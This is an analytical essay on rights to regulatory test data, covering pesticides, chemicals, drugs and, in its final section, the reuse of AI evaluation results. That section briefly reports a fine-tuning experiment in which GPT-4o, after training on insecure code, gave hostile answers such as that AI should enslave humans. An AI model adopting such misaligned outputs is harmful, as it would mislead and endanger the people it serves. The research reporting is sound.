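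The weedkiller atrazine was one of the two or three most heavily used pesticides in the United States. In 1983 EPA had 129 studies of it, found them insufficient and asked for more to fill 48 gaps, with the last due by November 1987. In 1989 EPA had 143 studies and listed another 51 that it needed. In November 1992 manufacturers still owed 45 studies, although the last deadline was not until August 1994.

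The government also caused some of the delay. The White House budget office held up EPA's requests for data on the fungicide chlorothalonil for eight months. As of January 1993, EPA still had not reviewed 3,900 of the 10,800 studies that makers of its highest-priority pesticides had submitted in response to requests from before 1988.

Still, the manufacturers had little reason to hurry, because EPA had to lift any suspension as soon as the missing data arrived. Between August 1991 and February 1992, the agency sent 70 notices of intent to suspend. In 53 of these cases, the firm submitted the data before it had used up its procedural rights and, according to Hornstein, was no worse off for missing the deadline.

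These figures also suggest that a threat to sales gets firms to submit data. The 53 firms had missed their deadlines despite having a right to compensation all along, but they produced the studies fairly quickly once their sales were threatened.

A hypothetical example shows why a compensation right does little to discourage delay. Suppose a firm must spend $10 million on tests of a pesticide that earns $5 million a year, and there is a 20% chance that the results will force the product off the market. At an interest rate of 8%, putting off the tests for two years saves about $1.4 million. The firm also avoids the risk of losing two years of earnings, which is worth 0.2 × $5 million × 2 = $2 million. If a competitor will pay $5 million for the data when the tests are done, waiting costs the firm at most $0.7 million in interest on that payment. The firm therefore still gains at least $2.7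 million by delaying. To remove the gain, compensation would have to be far larger than the cost of the tests, or EPA would need the power to fine late firms.

Many of the studies that firms did submit were poor. EPA classed about a quarter of the studies of its highest-priority pesticides as unacceptable, and another quarter as "upgradable" or "supplementary". In its own review, the agency attributed this partly to its unclear guidance. Fraud was also a problem. In May 1993 EPA told 13 companies to replace more than 290 studies by Craven Laboratories, a Texas testing firm, after 12 former Craven employees admitted wrongdoing.

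Hornstein argues that there was "no real market incentive for registrants to produce especially good data", and that there were some obvious incentives not to produce damning data. He mentions the right to compensation only as a caveat in a footnote. That caveat has some force, because a follow-on applicant has no use for a study that EPA has rejected. A data right therefore gives a firm some reason to meet EPA's standard, but no reason to exceed it, for instance by using more animals than the guidelines require to detect a rarer cancer. Such a study would cost more and be more likely to find harm, and a competitor would need it no more than an ordinary one.

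Compulsory tests sometimes found signs of harm. Studies that followed EPA's 1983 request, together with other data, indicated that atrazine could cause cancer and heart disorders. One manufacturer disputed the size of the risk, and EPA later accepted that a better reading of a study in dogs suggested a smaller heart risk. The makers of such a popular product probably would not have commissioned all of this research just to recover part of its cost from competitors.

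EPA's treatment of another weedkiller, amitrole, shows how a regulator can make a firm want more data. EPA assumed by default that no dose of a substance that caused tumours in animals was entirely safe. Some scientists thought that amitrole caused thyroid tumours only above a certain dose, which would have meant a lower risk, but EPA would not change its assumption without evidence on how the tumours arose. The manufacturer therefore had a good reason to look for that evidence, although it couldn't produce enough to persuade the agency. Such an assumption encourages a firm to do more research only if it expects the results to make its product look safer.

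Hornstein's main remedies for late and inadequate data were penalties. He wanted Congress to set a date after which EPA would automatically suspend any high-priority pesticide with significant data gaps that its makers could have filled. He also wanted EPA to be able to fine firms for late studies and avoidable defects. He did not suggest paying data submitters more.

### Gaps in REACH registrations

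The EU's experience with industrial chemicals is similar in that REACH got companies to file a great deal of information by its registration deadlines, but many registrations had significant shortcomings, as even Cefic acknowledges. German government scientists who audited registrations of high-volume chemicals in the 2010s found many that lacked required data or gave poor reasons for leaving them out.

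ECHA looks for such gaps through compliance checks. REACH originally required it to check 5% of registrations, and in 2020 the EU raised this to 20%. Suppose a firm leaves out a study that would cost €100,000 and has a one-in-five chance that ECHA will notice and demand it. Ignoring penalties, the omission reduces its expected cost from €100,000 to €20,000. If a later registrant would pay half, the comparison is between €50,000 and €10,000. The right to a contribution makes compliance cheaper, but it makes getting caught cheaper by the same proportion, so leaving out the study still costs only a fifth as much. (ECHA doesn't choose registrations at random, so the risk is greater for a firm with an obvious gap.)

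Joint registration probably improves data quality in some ways and worsens it in others. When ten firms share a €500,000 study, each pays €50,000, so they have less reason to fight over whether it is necessary. But if the lead registrant commissions a poor study, every member's registration has the same defect, and none has a competing study that might reveal it.

### Do longer rights bring more drugs to market?

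The best measurements come from medicines, where drug companies have kept detailed records of both failed and successful projects. A new drug usually has both a patent and data exclusivity for its clinical trials, so it is hard to tell what data exclusivity adds.

Gaessler and Wagner (2020), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, avoid this problem by studying drugs that lost their patents during development, which left data exclusivity as their only protection.

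Suppose data exclusivity lasts ten years from approval. If a drug's patent would have lasted twelve years after approval, losing the patent cuts the company's expected time without competitors from twelve years to ten. If the patent would have lasted nine years, losing it changes nothing, because data exclusivity would have outlasted it. The loss therefore varies by drug, so one can check whether companies that lose more time are more likely to give up on the drug.

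A simple comparison could still mislead, because competitors don't challenge patents at random and may, for example, concentrate on the most promising drugs. The paper therefore uses instrumental variables, a statistical method that here relies on a factor that affects the outcome of a patent dispute but is unrelated to how good the drug is.

A project run by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition found that shorter exclusivity makes a drug less likely to reach the market. The version of the study published in 2022 reports that the effect of losing a year of exclusivity comes largely from patents that fell early in development and from large companies that develop original drugs. The timing makes sense, since a company that loses its patent early has not yet paid for most of its trials and can still save the money. Large companies may react more strongly because they have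 other projects to spend it on, while a small firm with a single drug has less choice.

This is good evidence that the expected length of protection affects whether companies finish developing a drug. It also suggests that data exclusivity keeps some projects going that would otherwise end when a patent fails. Since companies cannot sell a new drug without clinical trials, more finished projects mean more trials.

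However, the study measures whether drugs reach the market, not how well companies test them. A company might respond to longer protection by paying for larger trials or by running the same trials on more drugs. The result also cannot show whether companies look for side effects that regulators have not asked about. Regulatory requirements determine which trials a company must run, and exclusivity helps determine whether the drug is worth the expense.

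### Paying for a test whatever it shows

Congress took a different approach to trials in children in 1997, when it offered companies six extra months of protection against competitors for running them. Doctors had long given children drugs tested only in adults, and companies had little reason to run further trials because children were usually a small part of the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes to a company requesting specific trials, which the company can decline. If the company runs them as requested, it gets six months on top of its existing patents and exclusivity periods. The extension covers all its products with the same active ingredient, including those for adults.

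This isn't a right in the trial data as such, because what the company gets is a longer period without competitors for the drug. But it is closer than exclusive use under FIFRA to a pure reward for testing. The drug is already on sale, so the trials are not the price of entering the market. (Since 2003 FDA has also had the power to require paediatric studies of many drugs, so evidence from later years mixes the reward with a requirement.)

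The company also gets the six months whatever the trials show. The reward R therefore no longer depends on a favourable result, and the condition for when testing pays becomes

G + R − C − qL > 0

In the earlier example with even odds of a bad result, the right had to be worth more than 62 for the firm to test. If the firm earns the reward whatever the result, the right only has to be worth more than 31. A bad result in children may also cost a firm less than the 50 assumed in that example, since most of its sales are to adults.

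The reward was often very large. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li and colleagues, 2007) examined nine drugs that had earned the extension. It compared the cost of the trials, estimated from company reports to FDA, with what six more months of protected sales would bring in after tax. The net return ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. One company earned more than 73 times what it had spent, while another lost about two thirds of its outlay.

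The range is wide because the reward's value depends on how much of the drug adults buy, not on the cost of the trials or how badly children need them. A company has a strong reason to test a best-selling blood-pressure drug in children even if few children would ever take it, while a drug that many children take may stay untested if it earns little. Congress could have got companies to run many of the more profitable trials with a much smaller reward.

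The study does not show how many trials the programme caused. It covers only nine drugs that had already qualified for the reward, so it leaves out companies that turned FDA down, and some of the nine might have been tested anyway. But if a company ignored a market for years and then ran trials worth many times their cost, the reward is a very plausible explanation.

Some of these trials produced results unfavourable to the drugs. Several makers of antidepressants tested them in children and teenagers to earn the extension. In 2004 FDA pooled 24 short trials of antidepressants in young people, including trials of this kind, and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those who took the drugs, against 2% of those on a placebo. It then required its most prominent type of warning on the labels. In most of the trials in depressed children, the drugs also did not do clearly better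 than a placebo.

This is probably the best example of a reward that produced results companies would have preferred not to have. It doesn't show that they expected those results. They may have thought that the trials would go well, or that a poor result in children would hardly reduce sales to adults. FDA also decided which trials it wanted, so companies had less freedom to design studies that were unlikely to find a problem. The reward would have worked less well if it had depended on favourable results, or if companies had chosen the tests.

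### A new trial of an old drug

Colchicine is a much older case of a drug that nobody had tested properly. Doctors have used it against gout for centuries, and several American companies sold it cheaply without FDA approval. In 2006 the agency announced a campaign to make sellers of unapproved drugs get approval or stop selling them. One company, URL Pharma, ran a trial in about 185 patients with gout attacks and found that a low dose worked about as well as the higher dose doctors had often used, with fewer side effects.

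FDA approved URL Pharma's brand of colchicine, Colcrys, in 2009. The company received three years of exclusivity for gout attacks and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. It sued to get the unapproved versions off the market, and in 2010 FDA ordered their makers to stop. Kesselheim and Solomon (2010) report in *Incentives for Drug Development* that the price rose from 9 cents to $4.85 a pill.

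The prospect of exclusivity led to a useful trial that nobody had run in the decades when anyone could sell the drug. But the reward had little connection with the trial's cost, because the trial lasted only about a week for each patient and the price increase applied to every pill. FDA could perhaps have obtained the same information by paying for the trial itself.

The company also took a fairly small risk. People had used colchicine for so long that a trial was unlikely to show that it didn't work, and doctors already knew that an overdose could be fatal. The case therefore supports the view that exclusivity can pay for neglected tests that are likely to succeed, but it has little bearing on tests whose results a company expects to harm its product.

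### Protection from lawsuits

A firm that submits data to a regulator may also gain a defence against people who say its product harmed them. In the United States, this defence became much more valuable to pesticide makers in June 2026.

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. He sued in Missouri, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), with seven of the nine justices holding that FIFRA barred the claim. The act forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and its regulations required Monsanto to use that label. The majority concluded that a Missouri jury therefore could not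 hold the company liable for omitting the warning.

The Court did not decide whether glyphosate, the active ingredient, causes cancer. It relied on EPA's repeated conclusion, based on test data, that this was unlikely. EPA reviewers called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen in 1985, according to Aidala, Burchi and Hansen (2026), in *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell*. EPA's scientific advisers considered the evidence equivocal, and the agency changed its classification after another animal study. Since 1991 it has maintained that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, although the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015 and a federal appeals court set aside EPA's 2020 decision on it in 2022.

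The sums involved are far larger than the price of a test. Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports that the ruling cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of thousands of other claims. That is about 3,000 times EPA's average price for a cancer study in rats and mice. The Supreme Court has since sent back another case, in which a California man had won $28 million, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*.

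The protection applies at least where EPA has evaluated the risk in question, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *SCOTUS*, which advises companies to maintain a strong record before the agency. The protection is less certain where EPA never evaluated the risk. Aidala and colleagues add that people may still be able to sue over a product's design, a manufacturing defect, fraud, a broken warranty or negligent testing. States can still ban a pesticide outright.

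For a risk that EPA has not yet assessed, the decision should make testing more attractive. In the earlier example, an adverse result had a 20% chance and would cost the firm $50 million, so the data right had to be worth more than $20 million. Now suppose that a favourable result would also save the firm $15 million in lawsuits it would face even if the product were safe. The expected saving is 0.8 × $15 million = $12 million, which raises the firm's own gain from $4 million to $16 million. The data right then has to be worth only a little over $5 million.

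This defence reduces a firm's legal risk but, unlike a data right, does nothing about free riding. A follow-on seller with the same approved label can presumably use the defence even if it never paid for a study, because EPA's conclusion applies to the chemical regardless of who tested it.

The defence may also help a firm after a moderately bad result. If EPA responds by requiring a mild warning, a jury cannot award damages for the firm's failure to print a stronger one. The firm would still lose customers, and it could lose the registration if the result were bad enough.

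But once EPA has reached a favourable conclusion, the same ruling gives the firm less reason to keep testing. Another study finding no harm would add little to its existing defence, while one finding harm might lead EPA to require a warning. Justice Jackson, dissenting with Justice Gorsuch, argued that lawsuits can have an "information-forcing effect" because the threat of liability encourages manufacturers to keep track of every injury their products might cause and to update their labels.

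The majority answered that EPA can learn about new risks itself, for example through its periodic reviews and its power to demand more studies. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about new evidence of unreasonable adverse effects, or face civil and criminal penalties. These safeguards help, but the reporting duty covers only what a firm knows, so a firm can avoid having bad results to report by not commissioning the study. Hornstein's account of reregistration also suggests that EPA may wait years for the studies it demands.

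Jackson is probably right that the decision weakens one reason to look for new risks, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Lawsuits can also discourage research, as Wagner argues, because a firm's own studies may help the people who sue it. It is too early to measure which effect is larger. In a few years, it would be useful to compare voluntary studies of pesticides whose cancer risk EPA has already assessed with voluntary studies of pesticides whose cancer risk is still an open question.

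## What do these rights cost competitors and the public?

The oldest objection to data rights is that they keep competitors out of the market. In 1977 EPA told senators that exclusive use "will reduce competition and the right to entry", according to *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*. The Justice Department feared that high compensation would price out small manufacturers and so extend a patent monopoly. It added that inventors could use their data rights to control what formulators did with an ingredient after buying it. In its Supreme Court brief, EPA cited a Senate committee's count of about 400 manufacturers of basic pesticide chemicals, of which only some 40 developed new ones, so exclusive use would mostly protect about a tenth of the manufacturers from competition by the rest.

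Senator Leahy's reply, that patents would mostly keep competitors out during the ten years of exclusive use anyway, holds only if a product reaches the market quickly. A US patent now lasts 20 years from filing. If EPA registers the product within ten years of the patent filing, exclusive use ends no later than the patent and adds nothing. If registration takes twelve years, exclusive use adds two years, or five if the firm earns the full extension for minor uses. An ingredient that nobody can patent gets all ten years as extra protection.

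Test data may not be the main obstacle for small firms. *Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations* quotes a 1983 article by Davies, who argued that a small firm could not start making pesticides even if every regulatory requirement disappeared, because it would still need a factory, a sales network, and the cash to buy patent licences or screen large numbers of chemicals. But the data made a difference even to PPG, which had plenty of money. The arbitrators found that Stauffer's data had brought PPG's copy of butylate to market about five years sooner.

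Later evidence on prices comes from a lawsuit over payments to distributors rather than data rights. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and a group of states sued the pesticide makers Syngenta and Corteva, alleging that they paid distributors to avoid generic products after the patents on six active ingredients had expired. In its complaint, the FTC (2024) says that generic manufacturers normally enter once patents and regulatory exclusivity end, relying on the original toxicology data, and that prices then fall dramatically. The FTC's *Plaintiffs' Consolidated Brief in Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the two companies themselves expected unrestricted generic entry to "crater prices". An FTC official estimated that the payments raised what farmers paid by around 20%, according to AgWeb's *FTC Sues Pesticide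 Makers, Alleging Price Scheme*. Corteva has since settled, and in October 2026 the court refused to rule for Syngenta without a trial, according to the FTC's case page.

The 20% figure comes from an allegation about loyalty payments, not a measurement of how data rights affect prices, but it gives a rough idea of what a year without generic competition might cost. Suppose farmers spend $120 million a year on a weedkiller that would cost them $100 million if generics were on sale. Two years of exclusive use beyond the patent would cost them an extra $40 million, about four times the older EPA estimate for a full set of tests on a food-crop pesticide. Much of that money goes to the inventor as a reward, so it isn't simply wasted, but farmers pay it whether or not the right led to any extra testing.

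### When do firms repeat a test?

A follow-on applicant that cannot get permission during the exclusive-use period has to repeat the tests or wait. Repeating them makes sense only if no patent blocks the product and enough of the ten years remains.

Suppose an applicant could earn $3 million a year from an unpatented ingredient. Repeating the tests would cost $10 million and take five years, including EPA's review. If it waited for exclusive use to end, it would owe $5 million in compensation instead, so repeating the tests costs $5 million more. An applicant that starts on the day EPA registers the original product can enter the market five years early and earn an extra $15 million, so it repeats the tests. One that starts four years later can enter only one year early, which is worth $3 million, so it waits.

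Even in the first case, the two firms could avoid the duplication. The data submitter could sell its competitor permission to use the data starting in five years, when the competitor would enter the market anyway, and both would be better off. But the submitter may think the competitor is bluffing, or hope that a $10 million bill will deter it. Unnecessary tests are therefore most likely when the firms disagree about whether the competitor would repeat the tests.

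Such tests use many animals. A standard cancer study in rats requires at least 400. Duplicate testing can also involve people, since medicines need safety data too. Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro, legal scholars quoted in the 1986 note, warned that keeping data secret could "encourage potentially hazardous duplicate human testing".

In 1972, Congress debated the duplication of safety tests. The inventors' trade association said that repeating tests would be useful because it would help establish whether a pesticide was safe. The Senate's commerce committee thought it would take money from research on new products. The agriculture committee expected little duplication, since a second firm could pay for part of the first firm's tests. By 1977, a Senate committee had concluded that the 1972 law, under which trade-secret claims blocked most reuse of test data, had led to duplicated costs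 and much less competition.

The trade association had a point about replication. In the 1970s federal investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest testing firms in the United States, had falsified or botched many of the studies supporting pesticides on sale. Independent repeat studies might have exposed some of this earlier. But competitors seeking registration also want favorable results, and they repeat the studies they need for approval rather than the ones that look suspicious. A regulator that wants replication would do better to order it for particular studies than to rely on competitors.

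REACH limits duplicate testing more strictly than FIFRA does, by banning repeat tests on vertebrates and requiring the owner of the results to share them. Compulsory sharing does not show whether the first test was necessary. In Great Britain, the regulator reviews proposals for new tests only for chemicals made or imported at 100 tonnes a year or more, although companies may also test animals at lower volumes. In 2024 the UK government proposed reviewing all proposals for vertebrate tests, whatever the volume, and has since moved that plan into a wider package of reforms.

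### Paying for the same data after Brexit

Sharing rules also apply only in the country that made them. Under a system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, most developed countries accept each other's safety studies as scientific evidence if laboratories follow agreed methods. But the system does not give a company the right to use another company's study.

When the UK left the EU, it kept the REACH rules as a separate system for Great Britain called UK REACH, but its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), did not receive the safety data that companies had submitted to the EU. About 20,000 chemicals on the British market already had EU registrations. To register them again in Britain, companies would have had to buy access to the studies from the groups of firms that had assembled them for the EU.

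The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) estimated that this would cost about £2 billion by 2030, or roughly £100,000 per chemical. Defra's impact assessment, *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), says the cost could range from £1.3 billion to £3.5 billion, depending on what companies did. Some might stop selling certain chemicals in Britain instead of paying. Others would raise their prices. In an earlier survey, around a fifth of firms said they had done so because of EU registration costs.

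Most of this money would have paid for tests finished years earlier. It would have been a transfer from companies selling in Britain to the owners of the data, some of which also sell there. The payments could not have prompted those tests, because nobody who paid for a study in 2010 expected Brexit. The possibility of charging again in each country might encourage firms to run future tests.

In March 2026 the government decided to require much less data from companies re-registering these chemicals. Under Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026), they will have to submit only their conclusions about the hazards, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, though HSE will be able to demand the underlying data later. The UK also intends to start from EU decisions and depart from them only for compelling reasons. In effect, it avoids most of the cost of the data by relying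 on the work of a regulator that has them. The 2024 assessment put the saving at about £1.4 billion over ten years.

Under this plan, HSE will know less about the chemicals on its market unless it asks. About three quarters of those who answered the question in Defra's consultation agreed that the change would not compromise protection of health and the environment. But most respondents were companies that stood to save money, and 55% of the non-governmental organisations disagreed.

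The legal problem also remains. Some companies told Defra that they might be sued for copying hazard figures, such as the highest exposure that should do no harm to people, from ECHA's public website without a licence. Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH reform falls short as industry warns of £500m+ compliance bill* reports that industry associations expect compliance to cost more than £500 million even under the new rules. According to Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH ATRm*, the head of another trade association said that industry had already paid more than half a billion pounds for EU REACH before Brexit.

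The law was still unfinished in December 2026. Jackson (2026), in *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*, reports that the consultation on the legal text was due to close on 10 November. The deadlines for full registration are now in October 2029, 2030 and 2031, according to HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)*. Westminster Brief's *REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) reports that a minister acknowledged this was the third extension. The UK Government (2023) had said an earlier extension would help companies avoid wasting money on EU data. Companies that put off buying the data have therefore done better than those that prepared early.

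### Public but not free to use

A study can be covered by a data right and still be open to the public. Under section 10(d) of FIFRA, members of the public can ask EPA for the health and safety data on a registered pesticide, even if the data would otherwise count as trade secrets. EPA withholds manufacturing processes and certain details of inert ingredients, unless it decides disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

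Section 10(g) prevents EPA from knowingly giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. Anyone who asks for a study must affirm that they do not intend to pass it on to such a company. The restriction makes sense because FIFRA cannot stop a competitor from submitting a copy to a regulator in a country with no data rights. In its Supreme Court brief, EPA said that section 10(g) shut out most, if not all, of Monsanto's competitors in pesticide research. The restriction also means that a scientist who obtains a full study cannot safely post it online for others to check.

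Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, proposes that US regulators use this kind of selective access much more widely, letting researchers and journalists see company secrets under conditions while keeping competitors out. One of his examples is from 1941, when the US Food and Drug Administration found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company, which had put machines for two different drugs next to each other. The agency published details of the manufacturing process that Winthrop had tried to keep secret. The scandal made the company reform, and the agency then introduced manufacturing controls for the whole industry. Other drug makers could hardly have learned from Winthrop's mistake if the agency had kept it confidential.

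In the EU, campaigners gained access to pesticide studies mainly by going to court. EU law presumes that the public interest in information on "emissions into the environment" outweighs a company's commercial interests. The main dispute was over what counts as an emission:

- **Imidacloprid, 2016.** A Dutch bee-protection group asked for studies of this insecticide, which Bayer makes. The EU's Court of Justice held that emissions are not limited to what comes out of factories. They include pesticides released in normal use, and information about them includes studies of their longer-term effects under realistic conditions.
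- **Glyphosate, 2016 and 2018.** On the same day, the Court of Justice overturned a ruling in favour of Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network because the lower court had defined information on emissions too broadly. That court, the General Court, then decided in 2018 that the groups could not have details of the impurities in glyphosate and the composition of test batches.
- **Glyphosate, 2019.** The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had refused to release parts of toxicity and cancer studies to a researcher and four members of the European Parliament. It argued that the studies were about hazards, not emissions. The General Court annulled the refusals because the public has an interest in knowing how emissions might affect human health.

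Since March 2021, EFSA has had to routinely publish the studies in new applications, except for confidential parts. The same law preserves data exclusivity, so the remaining risk to a study's owner is mostly outside the EU, where someone might submit the published study to a regulator that does not ask who paid for it. Agreements between countries to respect each other's data rights would deal with this risk better than secrecy does.

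### Who chooses the questions?

Publishing a safety study lets outsiders find mistakes in it, but publication does not help when no study was done. McGarity, Shapiro, Mary Lyndon and Wendy Wagner have criticised how much control manufacturers have over what is known about their products. McGarity and Shapiro worried that faulty data would go undetected if regulators kept the data secret. Lyndon argued that companies investigate what helps them sell a chemical and have little reason to investigate its toxicity, and Wagner added that they may have good reasons to avoid investigating it.

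A regulator can specify the required tests, but the company still has some freedom in how to run them, including which breed of rat to use, and almost complete freedom in whether to run others. The choice of breed became an issue in research on bisphenol A, a plastics chemical that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In a 2005 review, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes found that 94 of 104 government-funded studies of low doses in animals reported significant effects, compared with none of the 11 funded by industry. Some of those 11 had used a breed of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen.

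The funding gap is striking, but it doesn't show that the industry-funded studies were wrong. Academic journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the 104 studies may also have given a distorted picture. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration published a large two-year rat study that found little clear evidence of harm at low doses, though some academic scientists disputed its conclusions. Both sides made choices that affected their results, and a right to payment for data would not have changed their reasons for making them.

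Lawmakers have tried to limit this control by requiring companies to report evidence of risk. Under section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA, a company with a registered pesticide must report additional factual information it obtains about unreasonable adverse effects. EPA's rules cover poisoning incidents and studies, including some unfinished ones, and the company usually has 30 days to report them. Section 8(e) of TSCA requires a company to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that an industrial chemical presents a substantial risk, unless it knows that EPA already has the information.

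These duties do produce information. In 1991 EPA offered to limit penalties for companies that searched their files for reports they should have made under section 8(e). More than 120 companies took part and handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. The offer probably encouraged them to submit doubtful cases too, but it seems very unlikely that they had been reporting everything they should.

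A company's failure to report safety information can go unnoticed for years. In 1981 the chemical company DuPont learned that PFOA, which it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her unborn child. EPA found out two decades later from a lawyer who was suing the company. In 2005, without admitting liability, DuPont settled EPA's claims about this and other information by agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The $16.5 million total was less than the cost of two full sets of tests on a food-crop pesticide.

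A company must also judge for itself whether a result is serious enough to report. Neither law requires the company to look for bad results, so a reporting duty works best alongside mandatory tests.

### Tests that companies pay for but do not control

An alternative is to charge every manufacturer a fee and have an independent body choose the tests and the laboratories. The body would publish the results for anyone to use. The fee would prevent manufacturers from free riding or blocking a test by declining to fund it.

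The best evidence for this approach comes from pollution inspections. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people check a sample of the readings. In their 2013 paper, they report that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and that the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to changing who paid the auditors. Measuring emissions is also much quicker than running a two-year cancer study, but a laboratory that depends on a manufacturer for its next contract has a similar reason to please it.

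Joint funding can also work for longer research. Since 1980 EPA and the motor industry have each paid about half the core budget of the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution and reaches its findings independently of both. Industry groups had disputed two studies that linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. In 2000 a team working for the institute reanalysed both studies and broadly confirmed their results.

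A levy would have difficulty funding tests on the scale needed. A 0.5% levy on an industry with $10 billion in sales would raise $50 million a year, enough for about 21 cancer studies in rats and mice at EPA's average price of $2.3 million each. But Syngenta submitted 190 studies on atrazine alone during one review, and there are hundreds of active ingredients. A public body would also have to decide which products to test first. Companies would lobby it to start with other companies' products, and legislators would be tempted to cut its budget.

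Data rights have the advantage when companies must submit test data before they can sell a product. Each company then pays for its own tests and wants to finish them quickly so that it can start selling, as the 1986 note points out. It also tests only products that it expects to sell, so nobody has to draw up a public list of priorities. A right to share the cost with later sellers makes this system fairer and may help some products with small markets. The system works well for routine tests with fixed methods, where a company has the least freedom to influence the result.

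Independent testing seems most useful for questions a company would rather not investigate, such as whether an approved product causes a harm that the standard tests don't cover, or whether a suspicious study can be replicated. The EU has had a limited version of this since 2021. The European Commission can ask EFSA to commission studies when there is serious controversy or conflicting evidence about a product. The EU budget funds these studies, so taxpayers rather than manufacturers pay to check the manufacturers' results.

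## Could one AI developer rely on another's evaluation results?

A generic pesticide contains the same molecule as the original, so a cancer study of one applies to both, apart from any impurities. An AI evaluation result is the recorded outcome of a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. These depend on the data, training methods and safety measures that the developer chose, so a result for one model does not apply in the same way to a model that another company trained separately. If one company's model refuses 198 of 200 requests for help with a biological weapon, a regulator could infer almost nothing from that about how often a competitor's model would refuse, even if the two score equally well in mathematics.

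AI results also go out of date faster. A sound toxicity study from 1985 can still describe a chemical today, but developers replace or update their leading models within months. Even if a model has not changed, an old result can become misleading as testers find better ways to draw out the model's capabilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists such improvements among the reasons for a developer to reassess a model. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

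Reuse is more plausible when two companies use the same model, when one company's model derives from another's, or when companies share their tests instead of the results.

### Hosting the same model

The nearest equivalent to a generic pesticide is a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download its parameters (the numbers that training produces). Several companies can host the same model and sell access to it. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files shows whether two copies are identical, so there is no equivalent of an impurity. The hosts can reuse the original developer's findings about what the model can do, which saves them and their customers the cost of repeating the tests.

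But hosts don't all run a model the same way. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis used problems from a mathematics competition to compare companies that hosted gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Several hosts' versions scored about 93%, while Amazon's scored about 83% and Microsoft's 80%. A Microsoft engineer blamed outdated software that ignored a setting for how much the model should reason.

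A drop like this doesn't necessarily undermine a finding that a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack, since a badly hosted copy is probably even weaker. Results about safeguards are less reusable. If the developer tested the model with a filter that blocks dangerous questions and a host runs it without the filter, the host needs a new test.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on medical notes and reuse the developer's evaluation results for everything it did not intend to change. That would save it most of the cost of testing.

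Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the training examples. In an experiment reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

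In the EU, who must assess a modified model depends on how much computation the modification took. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of its developer only if it uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. The AI Act presumes that a model needs the strictest oversight if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a third of that is about 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 6,000 short examples might take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of that threshold. The threshold spares small companies a lot of work, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether the original evaluation results still hold.

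A developer can make its results more reusable by testing modified versions of its model. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The modified model still did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. For those two dangers, the hospital could rely on this result more than on a test of the unmodified model, until someone finds a much better way to fine-tune it.

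### Products built on a tested model

Most businesses that use AI pay a developer for access to a model rather than training or hosting one themselves. Like pesticide formulators that buy from a registered seller, they can rely on their supplier's tests and help fund them through the price they pay, so the developer does not need a separate right to payment.

China has a procedure of this kind. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public there generally has to complete a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator. A product that directly calls a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with local officials. By the end of 2024 the regulator had 302 services on file, and local officials had registered 105 products that year under the simpler procedure.

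A model that answers questions harmlessly might still do damage once a business builds it into a product, for example by connecting it to a payment system. The Code therefore calls for developers to test their models with the kinds of tools and software that customers are likely to use. If a developer gives a model new tools or more computing power for each answer, or if products start using it in a materially different way, the developer may have to reassess it. A business that builds something unusual cannot assume that the developer's tests covered it.

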